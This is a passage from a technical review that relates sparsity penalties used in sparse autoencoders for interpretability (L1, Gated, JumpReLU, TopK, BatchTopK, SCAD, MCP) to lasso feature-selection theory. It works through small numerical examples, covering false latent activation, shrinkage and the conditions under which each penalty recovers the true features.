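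The two conditions interact when there is noise. The penalty weight λ must be large enough to stop noise from activating latents, and the λ required is inversely proportional to the margin by which the total falls below 1. With the same noise, a total of 0.95 requires a λ about ten times as large as a total of 0.5 does, so the penalty can correctly select only much stronger features.

Dictionary size has a milder effect on the minimum strength. Javanmard and Montanari cite a result by Wainwright in which the required strength is proportional to the noise and to the square root of the logarithm of the number of predictors. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 latents would raise it by about 15%. Javanmard and Montanari also show that no method can reliably detect a coefficient that is small enough relative to the noise, so part of the requirement is unavoidable.

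### Good predictions from the wrong features

The reconstruction can be accurate even when the condition fails. In the example with λ = 0.1, the reconstruction error is about 1% of the activation vector's squared length, even though one of the three active latents is false. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (van de Geer and Müller, 2012) describes selection as a harder problem than prediction. Selection also requires stronger assumptions.

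The lasso can also estimate coefficients well when it selects the wrong predictors. Meinshausen and Yu (2009) proved in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* that its coefficients can converge to the true ones even if the irrepresentable condition fails. With high probability, the lasso then selects all the important predictors, plus some false ones with very small coefficients. The first row of the table shows the same pattern. The guarantee requires a suitable penalty and small groups of predictors that are not too close to linearly dependent. If two equally sparse combinations of predictors produce exactly the same signal, we cannot use sparsity to tell which is real.

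However, a latent with a small coefficient may still represent a real feature. At λ = 0.1, an isolated feature with a true strength of 0.171 gets a coefficient of 0.071, the same as the false latent in the example.

Choosing the L1 penalty weight for predictive accuracy can lead to the wrong variables being selected, even when the irrepresentable condition holds. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved this for a case in which all variables are uncorrelated except for one pair. As the number of variables and observations grows, the probability that the most predictive weight wrongly includes noise variables approaches 1. A larger weight can select the correct variables.

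*Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008) explains that a penalty large enough to exclude every noise variable also shrinks the relevant coefficients a lot, which makes predictions worse. A smaller penalty shrinks the relevant coefficients less, and the noise variables it admits have coefficients too small to hurt predictions much. The L1 weight λ that is best for reconstruction is therefore likely to be too small for selecting features.

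### Thresholding and reweighting

Because false coefficients are often small, a second step can sometimes remove them. Javanmard and Montanari study the Gauss-Lasso, which refits the lasso's selected predictors by least squares, then keeps only the largest coefficients, as many as there are relevant predictors. In the example, the lasso solution at λ = 0.1 includes all three latents. Refitting them gives strengths of exactly 1, 1 and 0, which removes the false latent.

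Suppose k active predictors are perpendicular and one other predictor overlaps equally with all of them. The method raises the tolerable overlap from about 1/k to nearly 1/√k, or from 0.0125 to about 0.11 when k = 80. But it works only if k is known and the first step has kept every real feature. At λ = 0.7, only v is left to refit, so its strength becomes 1.2 and the true latents stay at zero.

Zou's adaptive lasso uses a first estimate to set a different penalty for each predictor. In the simplest version, each penalty is λ divided by the size of that predictor's first estimate. Starting from the strengths at λ = 0.1, the true latents get penalties of 0.117 and the false one gets 1.4. The second fit gives both true latents a strength of 0.883 and the false one 0, so it selects the right latents and shrinks the true strengths slightly less than the first fit did.

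Zou proved that this procedure selects the right predictors as the data grow, without the irrepresentable condition. The proof assumes a fixed number of linearly independent predictors and a good first estimate. An SAE with more latents than dimensions cannot have linearly independent predictors, and if the first estimate misses a feature, that feature gets an infinite penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues object that the two-stage procedure does not fit the single fast pass that makes SAEs practical on language models.

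### Do real SAE dictionaries meet the condition?

Chaudhry and colleagues state that dictionaries with more latents than dimensions necessarily violate the condition. This is correct if the condition has to hold for every combination of active latents and signs, because linear dependence always produces a combination that fails. But for any given token, only the features active on it matter. A large dictionary could therefore violate the condition for some combinations and still satisfy it for nearly all those that occur.

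The simplest guarantee uses only the largest overlap between any two directions. Zhao and Yu show that the condition holds if every overlap is smaller than 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of active predictors. Large dictionaries cannot meet this standard at typical values of L0. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that the largest overlap can only be so small when the directions cannot all be perpendicular. By the Welch bound, 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.0151, so the guarantee covers at most 33 active latents. Dictionary size has little effect on this limit, which is 37 for 16,384 directions.

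This guarantee assumes the worst case, in which all the overlaps add up. If the directions were random, positive and negative overlaps would mostly cancel, and the total for an inactive latent would vary around zero with a standard deviation of roughly √(k/(d − k)), where d is the number of dimensions. For 256 random predictors in 256 dimensions, with 32 active, this estimate implies that the condition holds 16% of the time. In simulations, Zhao and Yu found that it held 19.5% of the time with 32 active and never with 64.

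Applied to dictionaries of realistic size, the same estimate gives:

| Dimensions | Latents | Active latents | Inactive latents expected to break the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2,048 | 13 | almost none |
| 512 | 2,048 | 81 | about 21 |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 80 | almost none |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 160 | 0.02 |

The first two rows use the sizes and L0 range of Wright and Sharkey's SAEs for Pythia-70m. Random directions would easily pass at the sparse end of that range and fail at the dense end. Random directions in larger models would usually pass, so having more latents than dimensions is not enough to make the L1 penalty select the wrong features.

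The table is likely to be too optimistic because learned directions are not random. If related features point in similar directions and tend to occur together, their overlaps with an inactive related feature are mostly positive and add up. Eighty active latents that are perpendicular to each other but each overlap by 0.015 with the same inactive latent give a total overlap of 1.2, as in the small example.

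Published measurements of overlap do not show how large this effect is. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) plots the inner products between directions in dictionaries trained on vision models. The paper argues that a dictionary can contain closely aligned features as long as they are not active on the same input. That may be fine for the matching-pursuit method it proposes, which selects latents one at a time, but it is more of a problem with an L1 penalty, because when one of the two latents is active, the inactive one overlaps strongly with it. An overlap of 0.95 leaves only 0.05 for the inactive latent's overlaps with all the other active latents.

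*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the Babel function, which measures one direction's total overlap with a group of others, to compare whole dictionaries with sets of latents that are active together, again on vision models. The paper describes the result inconsistently, giving low overlap scores to dictionaries it calls coherent, which normally means high overlap. Either way, overlap among latents that are active together is only part of the condition, which also depends on their overlap with inactive latents.

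A higher L0 makes the condition harder to meet because more overlaps can add up, but it does not always increase the overlaps themselves. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on 50 artificial features in 40 dimensions. The average similarity between decoder directions was roughly lowest when the SAE's L0 matched the true number of active features, so setting L0 too low can also increase overlap.

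*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a related test that is easy to run on a trained SAE. The test relaxes the restricted isometry property, which requires small sets of directions to behave almost as if they were perpendicular, and checks it only where there is data. A strict version of that property implies the irrepresentable condition, but a loose one does not. In an example by Gauraha and Parui, four perpendicular active predictors each overlap by 0.5 with a fifth. The set satisfies a loose version of the property, but the fifth predictor's overlaps total 2, which violates the irrepresentable condition.

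No one appears to have published a test of the irrepresentable condition itself on a language model's SAE. The calculation would take little compute, since each token requires solving one small system of equations and taking one inner product per inactive latent. But it also requires a list of the true features, which is again missing. The support that the lasso itself returns can't be used instead. Javanmard and Montanari point out that, without noise and with a small enough penalty, this support always has totals of at most 1, whether or not it is correct. In the small example, all three latents are active at λ = 0.1, so there is no inactive latent that could violate the condition. A useful test would need supports from another source, such as synthetic data.

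## What do nonconvex penalties guarantee, and on what assumptions?

In the previous section's example, the L1 penalty activated a false latent because shrinkage had left part of each real feature unexplained. A nonconvex penalty levels off at large strengths, so it can avoid shrinking strong features and leave nothing for a false latent to explain. Statisticians have proved that some of these penalties select the right predictors even where the irrepresentable condition fails. But the real features must be stronger, and the loss may have several local minima where training can get stuck.

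### Three aims for a penalty

Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, describe three aims that Fan and Li set for penalties in 2001:

- sparsity, meaning that small estimates become exactly zero;
- little or no bias when the true strength is large;
- continuity, meaning that a small change in the data never makes an estimate jump.

All three depend on the penalty's slope, which is the extra cost per unit of strength. Take an isolated latent whose direction has inner product y with the activation vector. With the squared error halved, as before, the best non-zero strength z satisfies

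z + (slope of the penalty at z) = y

The shortfall therefore equals the slope at z, so it disappears for large strengths if the slope is zero there. Sparsity requires the left-hand side to stay above some positive value, because the latent is inactive for any y below that value. Continuity requires the left-hand side to be lowest at z = 0.

The L1 penalty has the same slope everywhere, so it biases even large strengths toward zero. A squared penalty has no slope at zero, so it doesn't produce sparsity. Penalizing the number of active latents makes the estimated strengths discontinuous. With a penalty of κ per active latent, a latent switches on when y exceeds √(2κ), and its strength jumps from zero to that threshold. For κ = 0.28, the threshold is about 0.75, so y = 0.74 gives a strength of 0, while y = 0.76 gives 0.76.

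### SCAD, MCP and the log-sum penalty

Fan and Li proposed SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation). The penalty's slope is λ for strengths up to λ, then falls linearly to zero at aλ, where a is often set to 3.7.

Zhang (2010) introduced MCP in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*. Its slope falls as soon as strength rises above zero, equaling λ − t/b at strength t until it reaches zero at t = bλ. MCP has the smallest maximum rate of fall among penalties whose slope starts at λ and reaches zero by bλ. It approaches L1 as b grows and a count of nonzero strengths as b shrinks to zero.

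*Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* (Candès, Wakin and Boyd, 2007) studies the log-sum penalty, which is proportional to log(1 + t/ε). Its slope keeps falling as t grows but never reaches zero. A smaller ε makes the penalty more like a count of nonzero coefficients, but also makes the fitting procedure more likely to get stuck in a bad local minimum.

| Penalty | Slope at zero | Slope at large strengths | Fastest fall in slope |
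|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λ | λ | 0 |
| SCAD | λ | 0 from aλ | 1/(a − 1) |
| MCP | λ | 0 from bλ | 1/b |
| Log-sum, scaled to start at λ | λ | near 0, never 0 | λ/ε |
| Count | infinite (a jump) | 0 | infinite |

These penalties help strong features much more than weak ones. With λ = 0.1 and b = 7, MCP gives the exact strength of an isolated feature if that strength is at least 0.7. For a strength of 0.3, MCP gives 0.233 and L1 gives 0.2. Both penalties drop a feature of strength 0.09.

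### Why overlap matters less

The derivation of the irrepresentable condition needs only one change. For an active latent, the inner product of its direction with the residual must now equal the penalty's slope at that latent's strength, instead of always equalling λ. Write **s** for the list of these slopes. If the support is correct, an inactive latent with direction d stays silent when

dᵀD(DᵀD)⁻¹**s** < λ

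Under L1, every entry of **s** is λ, which gives the irrepresentable condition. If every active strength lies on the flat part of SCAD or MCP, every entry of **s** is zero, so the left-hand side is zero however much the directions overlap.

In the example with u₁, u₂ and v, a penalty that never becomes flat can also keep v inactive if its slope falls enough. The weights total 1.2, so the slope at the two active strengths must be below 1/1.2, or 83%, of the slope at zero. A log-sum penalty with λ = 0.1 and ε = 1 meets this requirement and gives strengths of 0.949, 0.949 and 0. With ε = 10, the slope at the active strengths is still about 92% of the slope at zero, so the penalty activates v.

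### Loh and Wainwright's theorem

This argument shows that the right answer is a stationary point, where no small change lowers the loss to first order. But a nonconvex loss can have other stationary points with the wrong support, and earlier theory often left this problem open. For example, *Non-Concave Penalized Likelihood with NP-Dimensionality* (2009) proves that a good local optimum exists, but not that an algorithm will find it.

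Loh and Wainwright (2014), in *Support recovery without incoherence*, proved that with penalties such as SCAD and MCP, the loss has only one stationary point with high probability under their assumptions. That point has the right support, and its coefficients are the ones least squares would give if the relevant predictors were known in advance. Any method that reaches a stationary point therefore finds this solution. The result does not require the irrepresentable condition. Its main assumptions concern curvature, the amount of data and the strength of the real features.

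A nonconvex penalty curves downwards wherever its slope is falling, and the squared error must curve upwards by more than this. The error's smallest curvature is the smallest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix, the table of inner products between all the directions. In the regression version of the theorem, this eigenvalue, computed for the population the data come from, must exceed the fastest rate at which the penalty's slope falls.

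When a fixed dictionary has more latents than dimensions, some changes in the latents' strengths leave the reconstruction unchanged, so the smallest eigenvalue of the dictionary's overlap matrix is always zero. Loh and Wainwright's general theorem requires only restricted strong convexity, meaning that the error curves upwards for changes concentrated on a few latents.

The first section's example of three directions in two dimensions shows what happens when even this fails. Strengths of 0, 0 and 2 reconstruct the activation vector perfectly, and so do 1.2, 1.6 and 0. Under MCP with λ = 0.1 and b = 7, all of the active strengths are on the flat part of the penalty, so both solutions are local minima. An algorithm that reaches the wrong one can get stuck because no small change lowers the objective. L1 doesn't create a wrong local minimum in this example.

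The number of observations must be at least a constant times k log p, where k is the number of relevant predictors and p is the total number. Loh and Wainwright note that any method needs roughly this much data. As with L1, the penalty weight must also be large enough to keep out noise.

Every true nonzero coefficient must be large enough to lie on the flat part of the penalty, with a margin for shrinkage and noise. For MCP with perpendicular active latents and no noise, the theorem requires coefficients of magnitude at least λ(b + 1), compared with λ for L1. The nonconvex guarantee thus replaces L1's limit on overlap with a higher minimum coefficient size.

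The curvature assumption is easier to meet with a larger b, but the strength assumption is harder to meet, because the penalty curves more gently and its flat part starts further out. If a dictionary contains two directions with an overlap of 0.95, the smallest eigenvalue for that pair is 0.05. The error's curvature then exceeds MCP's only if b is above 20, so the theorem covers only features stronger than about 21λ. This restriction applies even if the two latents are never active together.

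### The small example again

The overlap matrix for u₁, u₂ and v has eigenvalues of 0.151, 1 and 1.849. With b = 7, the slope of MCP falls at a rate of at most 1/7, or about 0.143, which is just below the smallest eigenvalue. The whole problem is therefore convex, even though the penalty is not, and it has a single minimum. SCAD would need a to be above 7.6, about twice its usual value, for the same guarantee.

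With λ = 0.1, the flat part of MCP begins at 0.7. Features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, which is above both 0.7 and the theorem's minimum of 0.8. The MCP solution is exactly 1, 1 and 0, while L1 with the same λ gave 0.857, 0.857 and 0.071.

With λ = 0.2, the flat part begins at 1.4, above both true strengths, so the guarantee no longer applies. MCP still selects the right features, giving 0.933, 0.933 and 0, though it shrinks the real ones slightly. The false latent appears only when λ exceeds 0.5. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for selecting the right features.

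A count penalty also needs a suitable weight. If each active latent costs κ, the best explanations of u₁ + u₂ have these losses:

| Active latents | Half the squared error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| u₁ alone, or u₂ alone | 0.5 | 0.5 + κ |
| v alone, with strength 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.28 + κ |
| u₁ and u₂ | 0 | 2κ |

The count penalty selects the correct pair when κ is below 0.28. Between 0.28 and 0.72, it selects v alone, because v approximates the pair better than either real feature does on its own. A rule that allows exactly one active latent also selects v. The error occurs because the budget is too small for the number of features present. Removing shrinkage cannot prevent it, since the count penalty causes no shrinkage.

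### Reaching a similar result with convex steps

The adaptive lasso, applied to this example in the previous section, also shrinks strong features very little, but each of its two fits is a convex problem.

Fan and Lv explain that nonconvex penalties such as Fan and Li's can be fitted in a similar way, through a series of weighted L1 fits in which each weight is the penalty's slope at the previous estimate. If the first estimate is the L1 strengths above, the MCP weights are 0, 0 and 0.09. The next fit gives exactly 1, 1 and 0, without the slight shrinkage that the adaptive lasso left.

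The adaptive lasso gives missed features an infinite penalty, which permanently excludes them. SCAD and MCP give them a weight of λ, the same as under L1, so those features can re-enter the model if the estimates of the other coefficients improve.

Candès and colleagues tested repeated reweighting on a signal with 512 entries, 130 of them non-zero, which they tried to recover from 256 random measurements. Plain L1 missed 15 of the non-zero entries and produced 141 false ones. One reweighting reduced these errors to 6 and 132, and a second recovered the signal perfectly. However, the procedure may settle in a local minimum, so they recommend starting from the L1 solution.

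### Evidence from simulations

Zhang compared the penalties on 300 observations of 200 predictors, drawn in correlated groups. Each real coefficient was half the size of the noise's standard deviation. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which each method selected exactly the right predictors, using the penalty weight that was best for selection:

| Relevant predictors | Lasso | SCAD | MCP |
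|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 92% | 98% |
| 20 | 44% | 70% | 97% |
| 40 | 1% | 45% | 83% |

The lasso's disadvantage grows with the number of relevant predictors, as expected if shrinkage leaves a small part of each predictor's effect unexplained and these parts add up.

Loh and Wainwright tested larger versions of the example with u₁, u₂ and v, in which one false predictor overlapped with every relevant one and the weights totalled 2.5. As the number of observations grew, the success rate of SCAD and MCP rose from 0 to 1. L1 and the log-sum penalty never found the right support. The log-sum penalty's failure depends on its settings. Loh and Wainwright tied ε to 1/λ, which made the penalty's slope nearly constant over the strengths they used. A smaller ε would have made it less like L1.

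SCAD and MCP succeeded in cases where the theorem does not guarantee success. Each penalty's slope fell at a maximum rate of 0.67, while the smallest eigenvalue was only about 0.25 to 0.48 by Loh and Wainwright's formula.

But the curvature assumption matters in other cases. In a second test, every pair of predictors had the same correlation, 0.7 or 0.8, and the irrepresentable condition held. From 15 random starting points, SCAD and MCP reached several different solutions and recovered the wrong support, while L1 and the log-sum penalty reached a single solution with the right support. So replacing L1 with a nonconvex penalty is not safe for every dictionary.

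Nonconvex penalties can also take longer to fit. In a small test with 1,000 predictors (Du, 2025, *A Short Note of Comparison between Convex and Non-convex Penalized Likelihood*), the lasso converged in 31 seconds on average, SCAD in 86 and MCP in 92.

### The oracle property and its critics

Much of the enthusiasm for nonconvex penalties came from Fan and Li's proof that SCAD has the oracle property. As the data grow, an estimator with this property sets the truly zero coefficients to zero with probability approaching 1 and estimates the others as accurately as if an oracle had named the relevant predictors. Zou proved a result of the same kind for the adaptive lasso. It requires a first estimate whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations (*Adaptive Lasso, Transfer Lasso, and Beyond*, 2023).

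Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, called this "too good to be true". The title refers to Hodges' estimator, a classic trick for estimating an average. It equals the sample mean if the sample mean's absolute value exceeds n^(−1/4), and zero otherwise. For any fixed true value, it eventually does at least as well as the sample mean, and better if the true value is zero.

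Hodges' estimator can do much worse than the sample mean when the true value lies between zero and the cutoff. With 10,000 observations of variance 1, the cutoff is 0.1 and the sample mean has a standard error of 0.01. If the true value is 0.05, Hodges' estimator almost always returns zero, and its squared error is 25 times that of the sample mean. With a million observations and a true value at half the new cutoff, its squared error is 250 times that of the sample mean. As the sample grows, the range of true values where the estimator does badly shrinks, but its worst-case error relative to the sample mean's increases.

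Leeb and Pötscher proved that for every estimator that reliably finds the zero coefficients, the worst-case error relative to that of least squares grows without limit as the amount of data grows. This happens because the estimator usually sets a coefficient to zero when it is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with the available data.

Leeb and Pötscher also repeated Fan and Li's simulation of SCAD, in which five of the eight predictors had coefficients of zero, and SCAD did better than least squares. When they gave those five predictors small non-zero coefficients instead, SCAD's worst error was about twice that of least squares with 60 observations and three times with 960. SCAD did well when every coefficient was either very close to zero or large, and poorly when some were in between. For an SAE, the features in between are the weak ones near the selection threshold.

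Returning to L1 would not avoid this kind of problem if the penalty were still tuned to find the zeros reliably. Pötscher and Leeb (2007), in *On the Distribution of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, found the same kind of problem in the lasso, SCAD and simple thresholding when each is tuned that way. Pötscher and Schneider (2008), in *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator*, extended the criticism to the adaptive lasso.

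Wu and Zhou (2016), in *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection*, later sided with the critics and complained that most of the field had ignored them. They point out that, where least squares is available, nobody has proved that oracle estimators beat it at a fixed sample size. This comparison is impossible when there are more latents than dimensions, because least squares then has no unique solution. Leeb and Pötscher themselves accept that some shrinkage usually helps when there are many predictors relative to the data, though they doubt that sparsity is a good way to get it.

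One reply is to state how large a coefficient must be for the guarantee to apply, as Loh and Wainwright's theorem does. The theorem holds at finite sample sizes and covers only coefficients above that minimum, so it doesn't conflict with Leeb and Pötscher's result. It also gives no guarantee for the weak coefficients that the criticism concerns.

Econometricians responded by seeking a weaker guarantee. When a researcher wants to estimate the effect of one treatment and has hundreds of possible control variables, *double selection* uses the lasso once to find controls that predict the outcome and again to find those that predict the treatment, then keeps both sets. A control that both steps miss is probably only weakly related to the outcome and the treatment, so omitting it adds little bias to the estimated effect. *Valid Post-Selection and Post-Regularization Inference* (Chernozhukov, Hansen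 and Spindler, 2015) generalises this idea to estimates that are insensitive to small errors in all the other coefficients.

*Inference for High-Dimensional Sparse Econometric Models* (2012) presents double selection as a partial answer to the criticism and accepts that no useful procedure is valid in every possible case. *The costs and benefits of uniformly valid causal inference* (2021) adds that this kind of validity makes estimates much more variable. For interpretability, double selection suggests a way to measure one feature that a researcher has already chosen, but it does not reliably list all the features active on a token, as an SAE is supposed to do.

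### Applying the guarantees to SAEs

The theorems concern a single regression with known predictors, solved to a stationary point. For an SAE, that would mean fixing the dictionary and running a solver to convergence on each token. Even then, some SAEs would have too few activation dimensions to meet the assumptions. In Wright and Sharkey's densest SAE for Pythia-70m, with 81 active latents out of 2,048, k log p is about 620, which exceeds the 512 entries in each activation vector. With 80 active latents out of 65,536 in 4,096 dimensions, k log p is about 890. That is below 4,096, but whether it is far enough below depends on the unknown constant.

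The minimum-strength assumption is also unlikely to hold for every feature on every token, but a few weak features need not undo the benefit for the rest. In the previous section's example, 80 perpendicular active latents each overlapped by 0.015 with the same inactive latent. The overlaps totaled 1.2, so L1 would activate the inactive latent. If 60 of the 80 are strong enough to lie on the flat part of MCP, only the other 20 can contribute, and the total is at most 0.3.

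An SAE's one-pass encoder does not solve each token's regression, so the strengths it gives a token are generally not a stationary point of that regression, and the theorem does not apply to them. The flat part of SCAD and MCP can also be a disadvantage during training. If the encoder wrongly gives a latent a large strength, L1 keeps pushing that strength down. SCAD and MCP don't, so only the reconstruction error can correct the mistake, and it can't do so if the wrong latents reconstruct the activation vector perfectly.

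An SAE also learns its dictionary, so the penalty can favor the wrong directions. If features 1 and 2 often occur together with equal strength, a single latent pointing halfway between u₁ and u₂ can reconstruct both perfectly with a strength of 1.41. This reduces the sum of strengths from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active latents from 2 to 1. MCP also falls by half if all the strengths are on its flat part. Whether the merged latent lowers the overall loss depends on how often each feature appears alone in the training data, which the theorems do not cover.

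## How do the sparsity rules in current tools differ in what they distort?

Most newer SAEs control how many latents are active without penalizing how strongly they activate. This removes the constant underestimate of activation strength that L1 causes, but it introduces other errors. TopK activates the same number of latents on every token, however many features are present. JumpReLU and BatchTopK set any latent whose activation falls below a cutoff to zero, so weak features can disappear. Gated SAEs correct the activation strengths but still use an L1 penalty to select latents. No sparsity rule suits a feature that is always active or spread over many directions.

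The rules differ in how they treat a latent's reading, which is the number the encoder's weights and constants produce before the rule sets some readings to zero.

### L1 and Gated SAEs

An L1 SAE uses ReLU, which keeps every positive reading, so one number determines both whether a latent is active and how strong it is. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model to show why this is a problem. Suppose a latent's reading is 2 when its feature is present with strength 2, and interference gives it a reading of 0.3 when the feature is absent. Training can remove the false reading by lowering the latent's constant by 0.3, but the reported strength then falls to 1.7. Larger encoder weights could restore it to 2, but they would also turn a true strength of 5 into about 5.5.

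Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the two decisions:

active if w·(x − b) + c₁ > 0

strength = ReLU(s w·(x − b) + c₂)

Both lines use the same encoder weights w, but each latent has its own constants c₁ and c₂ and its own scale s. With c₁ = −0.5, c₂ = 0 and s = 1, the example latent outputs 0 when its feature is absent and 2 when it is present.

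The gate in the first line is a step function, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The training loss therefore adds an L1 penalty on the gate's positive readings and a second reconstruction, which a frozen copy of the decoder builds from those readings. Because the copy is frozen, the penalty does not directly change the dictionary. Together, the two terms are the ordinary L1 loss with a fixed dictionary, so the ideal gate is still the lasso solution. In the earlier example with u₁, u₂ and v, it would open for the false latent v, which the L1 penalty also favors. The closest counterpart in statistics is the relaxed lasso.

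To measure shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated how much a whole set of reconstructions had to be rescaled to minimise the squared error. Reconstructions from Gated SAEs needed almost no rescaling, while those from L1 SAEs had to be enlarged, and by more as the penalty weight rose.

To test how much of the improvement came from correcting the strengths, they also froze a trained L1 SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to a Gated SAE, so most of the gain came from better encoder and decoder directions. The L1 penalty had evidently distorted the dictionary as well as the strengths. Results got worse when the second reconstruction could also update the decoder, which is further evidence that the penalty distorts the dictionary.

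### JumpReLU

A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold θ. Pre-activations above θ pass through unchanged and the rest become zero, which statisticians call hard thresholding. A Gated encoder with shared weights is a JumpReLU encoder, so the two designs differ mainly in their training loss. JumpReLU's loss is the squared error plus λ for every active latent.

As with any count, this loss has no useful slope on a single token. The average over many tokens does have one, because raising θ switches the latent off on the few tokens whose readings were just above it. In words, the slope that Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive is

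(average rise in squared error from switching the latent off at θ − λ) × (density of readings at θ)

If switching the latent off adds less than λ to the squared error, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold. For an isolated latent whose activation equals its feature's strength, switching off at θ adds θ² to the squared error, so the threshold settles at √λ. The count penalty in the previous section gives the same cutoff, written there as √(2κ) because the squared error was halved. Features weaker than √λ disappear, and stronger ones keep their full strength.

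During training, only readings within a narrow window around θ contribute to the estimate of this slope. Too narrow a window makes the estimate noisy, and too wide a window biases it. The count penalty affects only the thresholds, so the encoder weights and the dictionary learn from the reconstruction error alone.

### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest readings on each token and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is the squared error plus an auxiliary term, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

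If the directions are perpendicular, the k latents with the largest readings are also the best subset of size k, meaning the k latents that give the lowest squared error. If the directions overlap, they may not be. Suppose the activation vector is again u₁ + u₂ and the encoder's weights equal the dictionary directions, as they do when Gao and colleagues start training. The readings for u₁, u₂ and v are 1, 1 and 1.2, so TopK with k = 2 keeps the false latent v and only one of the real ones. Best subset selection would choose u₁ and u₂, which reconstruct the vector exactly.

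Training could correct this small case, because some encoder gives readings of exactly 1, 1 and 0. But when there are more latents than dimensions, no linear encoder can give exact readings for all of them. JumpReLU has the same weakness, because a threshold of 1.3 would set v to zero here but would also do so when v's own feature is present with strength 1.

TopK's fixed number of active latents causes another error. If each feature has one latent and k is 32, a token with 10 features gets at least 22 false latents, and a token with 60 features loses at least 28 real ones. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number vary between tokens by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens. In one of their SAEs, the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The start-of-text marker, which carries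 little information, activated very few.

After training, BatchTopK switches to a single threshold so that a latent's activation doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch. This threshold is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged across batches. BatchTopK then works as a JumpReLU encoder with the same threshold for every latent. If all directions have length 1, it never detects a feature that is always weaker than this threshold. JumpReLU's separate thresholds can adapt to different amounts of interference, but for isolated features they all settle at √λ, so both rules impose a minimum strength.

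### Smooth nonconvex penalties

Researchers have also kept ReLU and replaced L1 with a smooth penalty that flattens out, much as SCAD and MCP do. One option is tanh(z/s), where z is a latent's strength and s sets the scale. At a strength of 3s, its slope is 1% of its slope at zero, so the penalty hardly shrinks strong latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic experiment with a tanh penalty as an example of why sparsity and reconstruction scores do not fully measure an SAE's quality.

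Another option is an Lp penalty, which sums zᵖ over the latents, where z is a latent's strength. Training starts at p = 1, which is L1, and gradually lowers p. At p = 0.5, the slope is 0.25 for a strength of 4 and 5 for a strength of 0.01, so the penalty pushes weak latents toward zero much harder than strong ones. Starting from L1 follows the same logic as Candès and colleagues' advice to start reweighting from the L1 solution.

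*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) discusses the log penalty and the trade-off behind all these curves. A closer approximation to the count risks more poor local minima, while a looser one such as L1 may need many more active latents for the same error. Smooth penalties, like L1, can also be lowered by shrinking the latents' strengths and lengthening their directions to compensate, so they too need a limit on the directions' length. A count can't be lowered this way. The paper's alternative adds random noise to the latents during training to smooth away poor minima, and on language model activations it gave sparser representations without a larger error.

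### The rules side by side

| Rule and statistical counterpart | Bias in strength | Bias in selection | Dead and very frequent latents | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 with ReLU: soft threshold, lasso | Understates isolated features by a constant | Activates false latents when overlap is high | Often many dead; strong, frequent latents are expensive | Penalty weight |
| Gated: relaxed lasso | Almost none on average | Similar to L1 | Original version needed dead latents restarted; fewest latents active on over 10% of tokens | Penalty weight |
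| JumpReLU: hard threshold | None from the penalty | Drops readings below each latent's threshold | Few dead in 2024 tests; more very frequent latents than Gated | Penalty weight, starting threshold, window width |
| TopK: best subset, if directions are perpendicular | No consistent direction | Too many latents on simple tokens, too few on complex ones | Up to 90% dead without countermeasures; at least as many very frequent latents as JumpReLU | k, auxiliary loss |
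| BatchTopK: hard threshold shared by all latents | None from the penalty | Drops features that are weak everywhere | Uses TopK's auxiliary loss against dead latents | k, auxiliary loss |
| Tanh, log, falling p: SCAD, MCP, log-sum | Small for strong features | Can settle in a poor local minimum | No direct comparison | Penalty weight, shape of the curve |

The frequency figures come from Rajamanoharan and colleagues' comparison of JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. Even in the least sparse SAEs, at most 79 of about 131,000 latents (under 0.06%) were active on more than 10% of tokens. Gated SAEs probably had fewer of these latents because they apply L1 to the gate, so a latent with large activations on many tokens incurs a large penalty, whereas a rule that counts active latents treats strong and weak activations the same. At a cutoff of 1% of tokens, the difference disappeared, and the less sparse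 Gated SAEs had considerably more latents above the cutoff than JumpReLU SAEs.

The share of latents that are dead depends heavily on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% were dead in TopK SAEs trained without countermeasures. With the auxiliary loss and an encoder that started as a copy of the decoder's directions, only 7% were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE. Gated SAEs no longer needed restarts once the L1 penalty accounted for the length of each latent's direction.

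### Comparisons from 2024

Each design was introduced with evidence that it outperformed its predecessors. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and L1 SAEs on three models with up to 7 billion parameters. They gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents to make up for the extra compute that Gated training needs. At many of the places tested, Gated SAEs matched the L1 SAEs while using half as many active latents.

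Gao and colleagues found that, in SAEs with 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than L1 and about as well as Gated. TopK's lead over L1 grew with dictionary size. In later tests at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK and consistently beat Gated.

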